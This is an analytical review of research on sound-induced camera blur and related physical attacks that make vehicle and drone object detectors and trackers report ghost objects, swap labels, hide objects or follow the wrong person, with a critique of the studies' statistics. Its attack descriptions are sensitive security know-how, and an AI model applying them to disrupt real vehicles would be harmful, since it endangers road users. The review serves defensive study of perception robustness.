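Altering attacks, like creating attacks, worked about equally well against Faster R-CNN across different streets, weather conditions and resolutions, and slightly less well at night. The paper again does not compare the results with random blur. In the team's road tests, altering succeeded in an average of 43.1% of video frames.

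### Why the five best pairs mislead

For each detector, Ji and colleagues list the five pairs with the highest success rates. Targeted swaps are harder than these lists alone suggest. For YOLOv3 on BDD100K, the listed rates run from 100% for bus to car and for stop sign to car down to 77.8% for traffic light to car, but the average for a chosen pair is 23.7%. Six classes form 30 ordered pairs, and the list leaves out the 25 with the lowest success rates.

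Some of the highest rates also come from very few objects. YOLOv3's 88.9% for bus to truck is consistent with eight successes out of nine buses. On BDD100K, Apollo's 68.4% for bus to car and 26.3% for bus to truck are consistent with 13 and 5 successes out of 19 buses.

Choosing the top of a list favours small groups, because they reach extreme rates by luck. If a blur can make the detector label 70% of all stop signs as cars, the probability that it mislabels all of four randomly chosen stop signs is 0.7⁴, or 24%. It would almost never mislabel all of a hundred. When all four are mislabelled, the list shows 100% for the small group and about 70% for the large one, although the true rate is the same.

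The paper's 16.6% average for Apollo on BDD100K probably counts every attempt equally, rather than every pair of classes. The four classes form twelve ordered pairs, and the five rates listed add up to 271.5, so a plain average over pairs would be at least 22.6% even if the other seven pairs never succeeded. If so, cars dominate the average because they are the most common objects in street photographs, and it mostly measures how hard it is to make the detector label a car as something else.

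### Which labels turn into which

Truck to car is among the five most successful swaps for every detector on both datasets, with rates from 92.1% to 97.8% for the academic detectors and about 75% for Apollo. The reverse swap is harder. On BDD100K, YOLOv4 labelled 97.8% of trucks as cars but 73.2% of cars as trucks. For Apollo, car to truck isn't in the top five, so its rate is at most that of the fifth swap, 25.8%.

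Buses follow the same pattern. The swap from bus to car is on nine of the ten lists, and the reverse is on none. On these lists, objects lose the labels "traffic light" and "stop sign" but never receive them.

This resembles the results for ghosts, where cars were the easiest objects to create and stop signs the hardest. With Faster R-CNN, four of the five best swaps on KITTI end in "person", compared with one on BDD100K, and the search also created ghost people more often on KITTI (88.7% of photographs against 65.0%). The same cause may make a detector prone both to report a class in an empty region and to assign that class to an existing object. Ji and colleagues name the most likely new labels but do not explain the asymmetry.

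Similarity between classes can't explain everything, since YOLOv4 labelled 95.6% of cars on BDD100K as people and 90.1% of people as cars. Such photographs contain far more cars and people than buses, so these rates are unlikely to be due to chance in a small sample. But the missing overlap rule matters most for these pairs. A car's box might be 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and a person's box inside it 40 wide and 100 high, which gives an IoU of only 0.2. If the success test accepted such boxes, some of these swaps were people who appeared in front of, or instead of, a car. A strict swap would need a "person" box with roughly the proportions of a car.

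In the first trials, the kind of blur seemed to affect how odd the red car's new label was. A slight vertical blur produced a related class, "bus", while rotational blurs produced "bottle" and "person". One suggested explanation for "person" is that the blurred car resembled a head. This is plausible because many photographs of people in COCO are close-ups in which a head fills much of the box. Kevin Fu, speaking to Northeastern University, calls such shapes "fake silhouettes". However, the evidence that the kind of blur matters comes from one car. Repeating the search with rotation switched off would test it.

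### Which swaps would change how a car drives

Of the 50 pairs on the ten lists, 27 are swaps among cars, trucks and buses. Whether these swaps would matter on the road depends on how the driving software uses labels. The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, documents in detail how one real system used them, though nobody had attacked that system. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

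According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as standing still. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

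The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the software first labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched between "other" and "vehicle" several times before changing to "bicycle". With each change, the software lost the record of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. The NTSB found that the software never predicted her path correctly and did not slow the car in response to her. Uber later changed how the software handled an object's history. Most of these labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so blurring the camera image might not have caused them. The human operator was also looking down at her phone.

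In software with those four categories, a bus labelled as a truck would still have been a vehicle, and the car would have driven no differently. If a pedestrian had been labelled as a car, the software would have predicted that she would follow the lane instead of crossing it. If she had been labelled as a hydrant, she would presumably have been classed as "other", and the software would have treated her as stationary even as she stepped off the kerb.

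The hydrant labelled as a person might have had no effect on a car running Uber's software. That software assumed no destination for pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk and could predict their path only from their observed speed, which for a hydrant is zero. Unless the hydrant stood directly in the car's path, the car would probably have driven past. A car whose software slows down near every pedestrian would brake, as Ji and colleagues expect.

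## What physical tests have shown

In their simulations, Ji and colleagues blurred the photographs by computer. To test whether sound could blur a real camera's images, they mounted a smartphone on a car and drove around a city at an average of 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. The phone stabilised its video optically and in software. A loudspeaker inside the car pointed at the phone from about 10 centimetres away.

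For each attack, they photographed the scene clearly and sent the picture to a server, which searched for a blur that would cause the intended error. They then played the matching sound, waited for it to become stable, and filmed for five seconds, or about 150 frames. With three kinds of error and four kinds of street, this gave them 12 videos and 1,800 frames, on which they ran the detector Faster R-CNN. The table gives each goal and the percentage of frames in which it succeeded:

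| Scene | Creating | Altering | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | a truck: 17.1 | car to bus: 81.4 | a person: 98.1 |
| City crossroad | a bus: 75.7 | car to boat: 54.4 | a car: 100 |
| Tunnel | a truck: 43.9 | traffic light to person: 15.0 | a car: 100 |
| Campus road | a person: 37.9 | car to person: 21.7 | a car: 95.2 |
| Average | 43.7 | 43.1 | 98.3 |

Ghost objects and category swaps can therefore occur for much of a five-second period in video from a real stabilised camera. It is much harder to tell from these numbers how often they would occur on other streets.

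### The choice of goals

The goals differ from scene to scene, and the paper does not explain how the researchers picked them. In the simulation, the search managed to create a truck in 19.6% of the BDD100K photographs against Faster R-CNN, a bus in 30.9% and a person in 65.0%. If the team had fixed its four creating goals in advance, and the road scenes were about as difficult as the photographs, the chance of finding a working blur for all four would have been

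0.196 × 0.309 × 0.196 × 0.650 = 0.008

or less than 1%. A video offers more chances than a single photograph, so this is a rough figure. But all four goals succeeded in at least a sixth of the frames, which suggests that the team chose goals the search had already reached.

That is a reasonable way to demonstrate an attack, but it means the average of 43.7% applies only to scenes where a suitable blur exists. An attacker who specifically wants a truck would first need such a scene, and about one in five scenes in the simulation qualified. In the two road scenes where the goal was a ghost truck, it appeared in an average of 30.5% of the frames. Multiplying the two rates gives about 6% of frames across all scenes.

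Ji and colleagues also report no control videos of the same streets, either without the sound or with a tone they had not matched to the scene. A real bus can drive into view at a crossroads within five seconds, and a dark tunnel can blur images without any attack. Someone watching the clips would probably notice a real bus, but the paper doesn't describe such a check.

### 150 frames are not 150 trials

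Consecutive frames of these videos are a thirtieth of a second apart. The car moves 23 centimetres in that time at 25 kilometres an hour, so the frames are nearly identical. The phone, the loudspeaker and the sound are also the same. If the detector reports a ghost bus in one frame, it will probably report it in the next, so 150 such frames provide far less evidence than 150 independent tests.

Statisticians express this with an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same clip, then n frames carry as much information as

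n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, all 150 count. With ρ = 1, they count as one. The differences among the four creating rates imply a ρ of roughly 0.22, so each clip is worth about four independent frames.

The average for the four creating videos is 43.7%. Its 95% margin of error would be 4 percentage points if their 600 frames were independent, but it is 39 points if the four scenes are treated as the sample. The average over many such streets could therefore plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 82%. For altering, the same scene-level calculation gives a margin of 49 points, which puts the lower end below zero and shows only that four cases are too few. The margin for hiding is under 4 points because all four results were close to 100%.

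The four cases provide even less evidence about any particular error. The team tried to create a bus only once, at one crossroad, and succeeded in about three quarters of the clip. This doesn't show whether buses are easier to create on the road than trucks, or whether that crossroad happened to suit the attack. It is also unclear whether the successful frames were consecutive or scattered through the clip.

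None of the ten rates below 100% is possible with exactly 150 frames. For example, 17.1% of 150 is 25.65 frames. Either the clips varied slightly in length or the count left out some frames, but the effect on the averages is probably small.

### Why the road is harder than the simulation

In the simulation, Faster R-CNN's rates for any ghost or any wrong label were all above 97%. Comparing them with the roughly 43% on the road doesn't show that real conditions halve the attack's success, because the two rates measure different things. A simulated rate is the share of photographs or objects for which the search found some blur that worked. A road rate is the share of frames in which a blur the search had already found still worked. If the sound had reproduced the blur perfectly and nothing in the view had changed, every road rate would have been 100%.

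Both conditions can fail. The stabiliser may produce a different blur from the one the server calculated, because the calculation is based on perfect compensation. A car travelling at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour also covers 28 to 42 metres in five seconds, so by the end of a clip the phone may be filming a scene that has little in common with the photograph used in the search. Repeating the test in a parked car would separate the two causes, but the paper reports no such test.

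Liu and colleagues did compare parked and moving vehicles, though with their laser-triggered patch instead of sound. These are their success rates in per cent, averaged over three detectors. The parked and moving columns are for the same dashboard camera and count the best 150 consecutive frames:

| Error | Simulated | Parked | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 95.3 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Creating an object | 94.9 | 91.1 | 44.4 |
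| Changing a print's label | 96.9 | 94.2 | 34.4 |

The attack worked almost as well on a real camera as in simulation, but its success rates for creating ghost objects and changing labels fell by more than half once the vehicle moved. The laser was also farther away in the moving tests, at about 50 metres instead of 30. The patch also looks very small from the far end of the approach, and in the parked tests it created almost no ghost objects beyond 12 metres.

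The pattern still resembles that of the sound test, where hiding also held up far better than the other errors. Hiding an object only requires degrading the image enough to push the object's score below the threshold, and many different blurs can do that. Creating a ghost truck requires the right blur over the right part of the street, so the truck-like shape may disappear if the blur is slightly too long or the car moves on.

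The drop isn't inevitable, since Zhu and colleagues created ghost objects in 86.4% of the best 150 frames from a moving vehicle. However, their printed patch contained its own shapes, and they had trained it to work in many scenes.

In Zhu's study, similar sound hid a plain stop sign in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames, while Ji and colleagues hid cars and a person in 95.2% to 100% of frames. This is probably because Ji's team searched for whatever blur would hide the object, possibly a very strong one, while Zhu's team used a blur meant to activate a print. A large, plain stop sign may also withstand blur better than a distant car. Neither team tried the other's blur on its own scenes, so the strength of the blur may have contributed as much to the 98.3% result as the search did.

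### A range of one metre, measured without a detector

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues varied the loudspeaker's distance from the phone between 10 and 120 centimetres and measured how much power it needed to make the phone's gyroscope register a false rotation of 0.5 radians a second. The power needed rose with distance, and at about 110 centimetres it reached the upper end of what they had used in the road test.

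The claim that the attack works from 1.1 metres comes from an experiment that measured only the gyroscope's output. The researchers report no pictures or detector errors from that distance. In the road test, they used about the same power with the loudspeaker eleven times closer. Sound pressure from a small source is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so the phone in the car could have received a signal up to eleven times stronger. The road results therefore don't show how the attack would affect pictures from 1.1 metres.

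Another test supports the claim that the false readings come from resonance, not loudness. The team played white noise, speech and ordinary tones at the phone as loudly as the attack signal, and none of them could control its readings as that signal did. But they don't report filming with optical stabilisation switched off, which would have shown how much of the blur came from the loudspeaker shaking the phone.

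Ji and colleagues consider attackers who place a loudspeaker at the roadside, attach one to the car, or take control of one already in it. A source 10 centimetres from the camera reasonably represents a loudspeaker attached to the car, but not one at the roadside. Many forward-facing car cameras also sit behind the windscreen, which reflects most ultrasound from outside. In the road test, the loudspeaker was inside the car with the phone.

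Cameras built into cars, unlike phone cameras, generally have rigid, fixed-focus lenses. Without a moving stabiliser, a false gyroscope reading can't blur the picture during the exposure. The researchers did not test any car's built-in camera, and they write in their conclusion that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". They present the simulations as guidance for protecting future vehicles.

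### Lane lines

The journal version of the work, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024), kept the five object detectors and added two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF. It reports that the attack was effective against both lane detectors.

A lane detector returns lines instead of boxes. UFLD outputs the positions where lane lines cross a set of rows in the image. LaneAF marks the pixels that belong to lane lines and groups them into separate lines. The definitions of ghost object and category swap don't apply directly to these outputs, though a lane line reported on bare asphalt would be close to a ghost object.

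The effect of blur on a thin line depends strongly on the blur's direction. A sideways streak of 15 pixels spreads a vertical line 10 pixels wide over 25 pixels and leaves it with at most 10/16, or 63%, of its contrast. It also shifts the line's middle by 7.5 pixels, which could matter to software that steers by the line. A streak of the same length along the line changes almost nothing except at the ends.

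### A webcam fixed to a loudspeaker

A physical test from Los Alamos National Laboratory, published in June 2026, used real vibration instead of spoofed motion. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues fixed a webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker and pointed it at a monitor that showed 100 COCO photographs, one at a time. They filmed each photograph for three seconds at each low bass tone, and also filmed it without sound for comparison. They then ran the detector YOLO11 on the videos. The webcam had no stabiliser, but the researchers think its light, movable autofocus lens made it sensitive to vibration.

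At the worst frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%. At most other frequencies, confidence changed little. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 10% is in percentage points or relative to the rate without sound. If that rate were 80%, for example, it would have fallen to about 70% in the first case and about 72% in the second.

The definition of the detection rate is a bigger problem. The rate is the share of all detections that have a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object that disappears completely is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the detector returns 100 boxes when no sound is played, and 80 of them meet the threshold, for a rate of 80%. If the vibration makes 20 of those 80 vanish, a quarter of the confident detections are gone, but the rate falls only 5 points, to 60/80 = 75%. If the vibration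 instead adds 20 confident ghosts, the rate rises to 100/120 = 83%. A category swap that keeps its confidence leaves the rate unchanged.

The fall of nearly 10% therefore does not measure how often sound causes ghosts or swaps, and the study gives no separate rates for them. Estimating these rates from its examples would be unreliable, because the captions of the zebra and traffic-light pictures seem to mix up the two errors.

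They present their method as a long-range attack but tested it only with the camera attached to the loudspeaker. The loudspeaker could shake the camera directly through the mount, and nobody measured what the sound in the air contributed. Their argument for long range is that low tones travel further than ultrasound and bend around obstacles more easily, which is true of sound in general but was not tested in this experiment.

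A rough calculation suggests that sound travelling through the air pushes a webcam only weakly. A sound level of 100 decibels, about as loud as a nightclub, corresponds to a pressure of 2 pascals. On the front of a webcam with an area of 20 square centimetres, that is a force of 0.004 newtons, or the weight of 0.4 grams. The net force is even smaller for a 100 Hz tone, because its wavelength is 3.4 metres and it presses almost equally on the back of so small an object. Resonance can amplify a weak push, so an effect through the air isn't impossible, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

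Distance weakens bass tones too. At any pitch, the pressure of sound from a small source is one-twentieth as high at 20 metres as at 1 metre. Focusing the sound into a beam would help, but the source would have to be several wavelengths wide, which is ten metres or more at 100 Hz. The researchers also suggest that several emitters could keep the sound inaudible outside the target area, but they did not test this either.

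The researchers acknowledge that they used one camera without a full stabiliser and a single fixed source. These limits conflict with their description of the attack as "hardware-agnostic". But the experiment shows that vibration alone can cause false detections, so a car without a stabilised camera is not automatically safe from them.

### Tests since the road test

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent repeat of the 2021 road test, and no published rates of ghosts or swaps from a sound attack on a camera built into a car. Much of the newer work on related attacks relies on simulation. Bouzidi and colleagues computed their acoustic blur instead of recording it. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao (2025) simulated electromagnetic interference with car cameras because data from real attacks were hard to obtain.

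Li and colleagues ran the closest physical test on a finished product with a stabilised camera, using a commercial drone. They ran ten separate trials for each tracking program and counted each trial once, which avoids treating frames as separate trials. But they measured whether the drone's software followed the wrong object, not whether a detector reported a ghost object or a wrong label. Their attack also did not need blur, because the false motion turned the whole camera and shifted its view.

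## From a wrong frame to a wrong track

A detector processes each frame separately. If it detects a person in two successive frames, its output doesn't show whether they are the same person. A vehicle needs this information because it can only calculate a person's speed and direction from their position at several moments. A second program, the tracker, links the detections from successive frames into tracks and gives each track a number.

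### How detections become tracks

SORT is one of five trackers that Li and colleagues tested in their drone study. For each new frame, it first predicts where every tracked object should be, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from imperfect measurements. It then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes so that they overlap as much as possible. If a pedestrian's box has moved 5 pixels to the right in every frame, SORT predicts that it will be 5 pixels further right in the next one, and the detection that best fits that position continues her track.

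Detectors miss objects and report false ones even without an attack, so trackers commonly start a track only after several detections in a row and delete it only after many frames without a match. A ghost object that appears in a single frame therefore never becomes a track.

Suppose a tracker starts a track after 3 consecutive detections and deletes it after 60 consecutive misses, and the results in different frames are independent. In the road test by Ji and colleagues, a ghost truck appeared in 17.1% of the frames in a city lane. At that rate, a five-second clip of 150 frames has a nearly even chance of containing the three consecutive detections needed to start a track. Deleting the track of a real object is much harder. An attack that hides the object in 90% of frames would cause 60 consecutive misses in only about 2% of such clips. Hiding it in 98% of frames would raise that to about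 76%.

In real video, errors cluster in neighbouring frames, which makes long runs of errors more common than this calculation suggests. A ghost must also stay in roughly the same place for the tracker to link its boxes.

The steep rise between 90% and 98% fits an earlier result. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an attack aimed only at the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect tracking, which no attack achieved at the time. In the later road test by Ji's team, hiding succeeded in 98.3% of frames on average, just above that threshold, though the threshold would differ for a tracker with different settings.

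Jia and colleagues also found a method that needs far fewer frames, called tracker hijacking. It shifts an object's detected box slightly over a few frames, so the Kalman filter calculates a false speed. The predicted box then drifts away from the real object until the two no longer overlap. Attacking three frames on average was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, while attacks aimed only at the detector reached at most 25%. The method used computed patches. Blur can also shift a box, but the result doesn't show that blur caused by sound could shift one precisely enough.

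### The wrong class and the wrong individual

Tracking introduces identity switches, which can look like category swaps. In an identity switch, the tracker assigns a track to the wrong individual, whereas a category swap gives an object the wrong class.

A category swap can occur without an identity switch, and vice versa. If the detector labels a hydrant "person" in every frame and the tracker keeps it on track 7, there is a category swap but no identity switch. If two pedestrians cross paths and track 7 continues on the second one, there is an identity switch, even though the detector labelled both people correctly in every frame.

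A category swap can also break a track. Some trackers link only boxes with the same label, so a hydrant relabeled as a "person" gets a new track with no history. Uber's software in the Tempe crash similarly stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

### Trackers that carry a memory

Some newer trackers have no separate matching step. MOTR, for example, represents each object's appearance and movement as a list of numbers called a query. For every frame, a neural network compares the image with the existing queries and with fresh ones for new objects, then outputs boxes and updated queries. Each update builds on the last, so one bad frame can affect many later ones.

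Bouzidi and colleagues tested two attacks on five trackers of this kind. The first, memory corruption, makes an object's query so different from its previous value that the tracker can't connect the object with its track. The second, query flooding, exploits the limit on how many queries the tracker can carry forward. It raises the confidence of unused queries until these ghosts push out the queries of real people.

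They measured the damage with HOTA, a score that combines detection and tracking. At a given IoU threshold, it is

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

Detection accuracy (DetA) is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones. Association accuracy (AssA) measures how consistently the detections of one individual share one track. The published score is the average HOTA over a range of IoU thresholds, multiplied by 100.

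Suppose a tracker finds the only pedestrian in all 100 frames of a video but gives her a new track number halfway through. Its DetA is 1. Each of her two tracks covers half of her appearances, so the AssA is 0.5. HOTA is then √0.5, or about 71 out of 100, so a single identity error lowers the score by 29 points.

This table shows the HOTA scores on MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos, for attacks that used simulated acoustic blur:

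| Tracker | No attack | Memory corruption | Query flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.1 | 52.7 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

MOTR's drop in performance under memory corruption came almost entirely from association. Its AssA fell from 70.4 to 44.2, while its DetA fell only from 49.9 to 47.4. The tracker still found nearly as many people but often failed to keep them on the same track.

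The query-flooding results provide less evidence of ghost objects than the name suggests. Identity precision, the share of reported boxes that belong to the right individual, fell by less than 3 points for every tracker, and many visible ghosts would have lowered it much more. Identity recall, the share of real appearances that the tracker assigned correctly, fell by 7 to 17 points. The blur therefore mainly made the trackers lose real people. Category swaps can't be measured on MOT17 because the task is to track only pedestrians.

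Direct changes to the pixels did more damage than blur in some cases. Query flooding, which changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, lowered MOTRv2's score to 39.3, compared with 52.5 for blur. The pixel attack needed only one frame at a time, while the blur lasted three. In one example, a single altered frame made MeMOTR drop all its tracks, and it did not start new ones until 15 frames later. In an example with blur, MOTR had still not recovered the original identities after 15 frames. SORT would have started matching again as soon as the detector's boxes returned.

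Bouzidi and colleagues ran all of these tests only in simulation, keeping the blur within limits based on camera hardware and on calibration data from earlier acoustic attacks. The attacker needs full access to the tracker's internals and about three seconds of computing per frame, roughly 90 times longer than a frame lasts in ordinary video. To attack a live camera, the attacker would need to predict the scene or use a much faster search.

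It is also unclear how much damage ordinary blur would do. On a sample of MOT17 videos, MOTR's score was 52.0 before the search began, 49.6 after 10 steps and 39.9 after 100. But the search starts from the weakest blur it allows, so the later blurs may be stronger as well as better chosen. A test with random blur of the same strength would separate the two effects.

### A camera that really turns

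On a drone with a gimbal-mounted camera, spoofed motion can disrupt tracking without blurring the picture much. The gimbal turns the camera to counter a turn that never happened, so the scene moves across the picture.

Li and colleagues tested whether this could make a drone switch from following one person to following another. In their simulation of a high-end drone, the gimbal could turn sideways at up to 2.35 radians a second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 30 frames a second, that turn shifts the picture by about 78 pixels from one frame to the next. In a daylight exposure of 1/500 of a second, it blurs the picture by less than 5 pixels.

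Suppose the drone's owner stands at pixel 500 and a stranger at pixel 580. Neither moves, so the tracker predicts that the owner will still be at 500 in the next frame. If the camera turns to the right, the owner appears at 422 and the stranger at 502. The stranger is now only two pixels from the predicted position, so the tracker continues the owner's track on the stranger. The detector has made no mistake, so this is an identity switch without a ghost object or a category swap.

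Trackers that compare appearance are vulnerable for a related reason. To save time, they search only the area around the target's last position. A sudden turn can move the owner to the edge of that area or out of it, and bring the stranger towards its centre.

In simulation, a trial counted as a switch if the tracking box contained the centre of the wrong target for at least ten frames in a row and stayed there until the end. It counted as a loss if the box overlapped neither target. Across five trackers and two drone models, 75.0% of trials ended in a switch and 93.6% in a switch or a loss. The table gives both rates in per cent, with switches first:

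| Tracker | No attack | Strong wind | Attack, high-end drone | Attack, mid-range drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 11.1 / 24 | 0 / 75 | 59.3 / 94.4 | 55.6 / 96.3 |
| UCMCTrack | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 68.5 / 92.6 | 61.1 / 87.0 |
| KCF | 0 / 0 | 17.6 / 17.6 | 70.3 / 94.4 | 72.2 / 87.5 |
| SiamRPN | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 83.3 / 88.9 | 90.2 / 93.1 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 92.6 / 98.1 | 97.2 / 100 |

The paper calls switching without an attack negligible, but SORT and KCF switched too often for that. Wind alone also made SORT lose its target in 75% of trials, so its combined rate of about 95% is weak evidence of what the attack adds. The switches are better evidence, because every tracker switched far more often under attack than in either comparison. The paper reports 108 trials for each combination, half with pedestrians and half with vehicles, but 108 trials can't produce a rate of 87.5%, so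 some combinations probably had fewer.

The physical tests used the high-end drone and two pedestrians about 3 metres apart, with ten trials per tracker in each set-up:

- On a test bench, with a vibrating device attached to the gimbal, the five trackers switched in 78% of 50 trials and switched or lost the target in 98%.
- On the bench with a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away instead, the rates were 84% and 96% of 50 trials.
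- In flight, with the device attached again, the drone's own tracker switched in 6 of 10 trials and switched or lost the target in 8.

With only ten flights, the true switching rate in those conditions could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. The paper describes no matching flights with the device switched off.

The attack's main assumption is that someone has already attached a device to the drone, for example while posing as a maintenance technician. The device also carries a motion sensor that measures where the gimbal points. Li and colleagues conclude from the loudspeaker test that physical access is unnecessary, but the drone in that test stood on a platform directly above the loudspeaker. They have not shown the attack on a flying drone without an attached device.

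The attacker must also own the same gimbal model to study its response, follow the positions of the drone and both people during the attack, and control one of those people. The scenes contained nobody else the tracker might have followed. The conference's reviewers noted that the flights covered few targets in controlled scenes, and that the paper doesn't fully separate the effects of the camera's oscillation and its gradual drift.

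### Why sturdier trackers switched more often

DaSiamRPN is a version of SiamRPN with added protection against confusing the target with similar-looking objects, and UCMCTrack compensates for camera movement, which SORT does not. Both switched to the wrong target more often than SiamRPN and SORT, their simpler counterparts. Wind barely affected them, so their designs help with ordinary disturbances.

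Li and colleagues explain that these designs preserve a track that a simpler tracker would lose. This helps if the track is on the right person. But once a sudden turn puts the stranger where the tracker predicts the owner will be, the same persistence keeps the track on the stranger. A tracker that recognises people well is also less likely to drift onto the background, so it is more likely to follow the other person.

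The evidence is stronger for appearance matching than for motion compensation. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN averaged about 91% across the two drones, compared with 61% for SORT and UCMCTrack. UCMCTrack's rate was only 6 to 9 points higher than SORT's, and it varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. UCMCTrack also had fewer switches and losses combined, so its compensation may have prevented some failures while turning others from losses into switches.

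For the drone's owner, a switch can be worse than a lost target. A drone that has lost its target can stop and alert someone, but the trackers' confidence stayed about the same after a switch, so a low-confidence alarm would not have gone off.

### From a track to a driving decision

A ghost object usually has to pass through several more stages before it can make a car brake. The car may combine the camera's detections with those of other sensors, track the result, predict where each object will go, and then plan a response. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and mapped the conditions under which an error can pass from one stage to the next. Two of these researchers also worked on the drone study.

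Their map of sound attacks on cameras includes the condition that the software gives the camera more weight than the other sensors. A ghost pedestrian produces no radar or lidar echo, so software that trusts those sensors more could reject it. When sound activates a printed patch that looks like a traffic sign, a detailed road map can also contradict the detector by showing no sign at that spot.

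Tracking can remove a brief ghost, but it can also fill the gaps in an intermittent one. Zhang and colleagues call an error intermittent if it appears in fewer than 90% of frames, and their rules allow tracking to make it continuous. All four ghosts in the road test by Ji and colleagues were intermittent by this standard. Once a ghost has a track, the car may treat it as present even in frames where the detector detects nothing.

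Prediction can make a car react to a false object that is still far away. In one example from the survey, an attacker uses laser pulses to make a lidar detect a car that isn't there. Placing this ghost directly in front of the victim is technically difficult. It is easier to place one further away that seems to move, and the victim's car may brake hard if its software predicts that their paths will cross. This only works if the ghost's movement stays consistent over several frames.

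The harm from braking also depends on how long the ghost lasts. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for five frames, or a sixth of a second, slows by only 1 metre a second. If the ghost persists for two seconds, the car slows by 12 metres a second, or about 43 kilometres an hour, which could easily cause a rear-end collision.

Researchers have rarely tested these later stages. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues list, only 4 were evaluated on a system that combines several sensors. Those 4 may not have changed how a vehicle drove, and some of the other 55 may have done so on systems that rely on a single sensor. But most published success rates come from systems that can't check one sensor against another, as many self-driving cars can. In the drone flights, the drone hovered, and the reported result is which person its tracker followed rather than where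 it flew.

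## What the errors say about detectors

Later stages of a driving system may catch a ghost or a swap, but they don't explain why the detector made the error. The results so far suggest an argument that detectors are fragile:

1. Blurring a picture adds no object to the scene.
2. The detector still reports a new object, or a new label, with high confidence.
3. Blurs that cause this are easy to find.
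4. The detector must therefore respond to local patterns that blur can imitate, and its confidence is no guide on such images.

### Two scenes, one picture

The first premise is true of the street, but the detector receives only the picture. In an earlier example, two thin posts with a gap between them, 0 0 9 0 9 0 0, blurred into 0 0 3 3 6 3 3. A sharp picture of one wide grey object with a bright stripe down the middle could contain the same numbers. Nobody could tell the two scenes apart from that strip alone, so reporting a wide object would be an understandable mistake. Reporting it with high confidence would be harder to excuse, because a full picture contains clues that the strip lacks. For example, if every lamp and kerb is streaked in the same direction, a soft-edged shape could easily be two posts.

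People might make the same mistakes. Ji and colleagues say their ghost regions are meaningless to a human eye, but they didn't test this on volunteers. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest large comparison. In it, 7,718 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose one of 16 categories. The pictures had 14 kinds of damage, six of them blurs, at strengths from barely visible to complete destruction. No neural network matched people across the whole range, and the few that did better at some strengths did so only slightly.

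Damaged pictures therefore often contain information that people use and networks don't. The comparison doesn't cover ghost objects, because every picture contained an object and the participants had to name a category even if they recognised nothing. A closer test would show people the blurred pavement and let them answer "nothing".

### How much a confident mistake proves

The ghosts in the first trials by Ji and colleagues had confidences of about 0.9, which seems to support the second premise, but the researchers had selected these examples. When Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues shook a camera without searching for a harmful blur, the detector's average confidence fell.

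Confident mistakes don't by themselves show that a detector's confidence scores are unreliable. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, calls a detector calibrated if its scores match its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated detector gets about 100 of every 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9 wrong. Collecting only those 100 could make the detector look overconfident, and a search that rewards confident wrong answers selects errors in much the same way.

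To measure calibration under blur, researchers would have to group all detections on blurred images by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. *COD10K-C* (2026) reports such a measurement for programs that outline camouflaged objects. Across various kinds of image damage, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.024 to 0.039 for one program and from 0.029 to 0.035 for another. The first program's gap grew by more than half, but at about 4 percentage points it is still small.

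Gaps can be larger for ordinary detectors. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports calibration errors of 8.5% on BDD100K and 8.7% on the street-scene dataset Cityscapes for its own model, and presents these as an improvement on a standard detector. None of these figures isolates motion blur in a street detector, which is the case the argument depends on.

Recalibration can't remove ghosts that score higher than real objects. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, a ghost's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and a real car's from 0.8 to 0.67, so any threshold that removes the ghost still removes the car. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) similarly explains that an attempt at temperature scaling failed because the method redistributes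 probability but can't separate right answers from wrong ones unless the model's scores already do.

Recalibration also doesn't restore detail. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a study in which recalibration brought a detector's confidence closer to its accuracy on foggy street images, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear ones.

### Chosen blur and ordinary blur

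How easy it is to find a harmful blur depends on whether someone searches for it or it occurs by chance. Ji and colleagues found one for most photographs by searching, but they published no comparison with random blur. Their search measures the worst case within its limits, while a driver on a rough road is mainly concerned with the average case.

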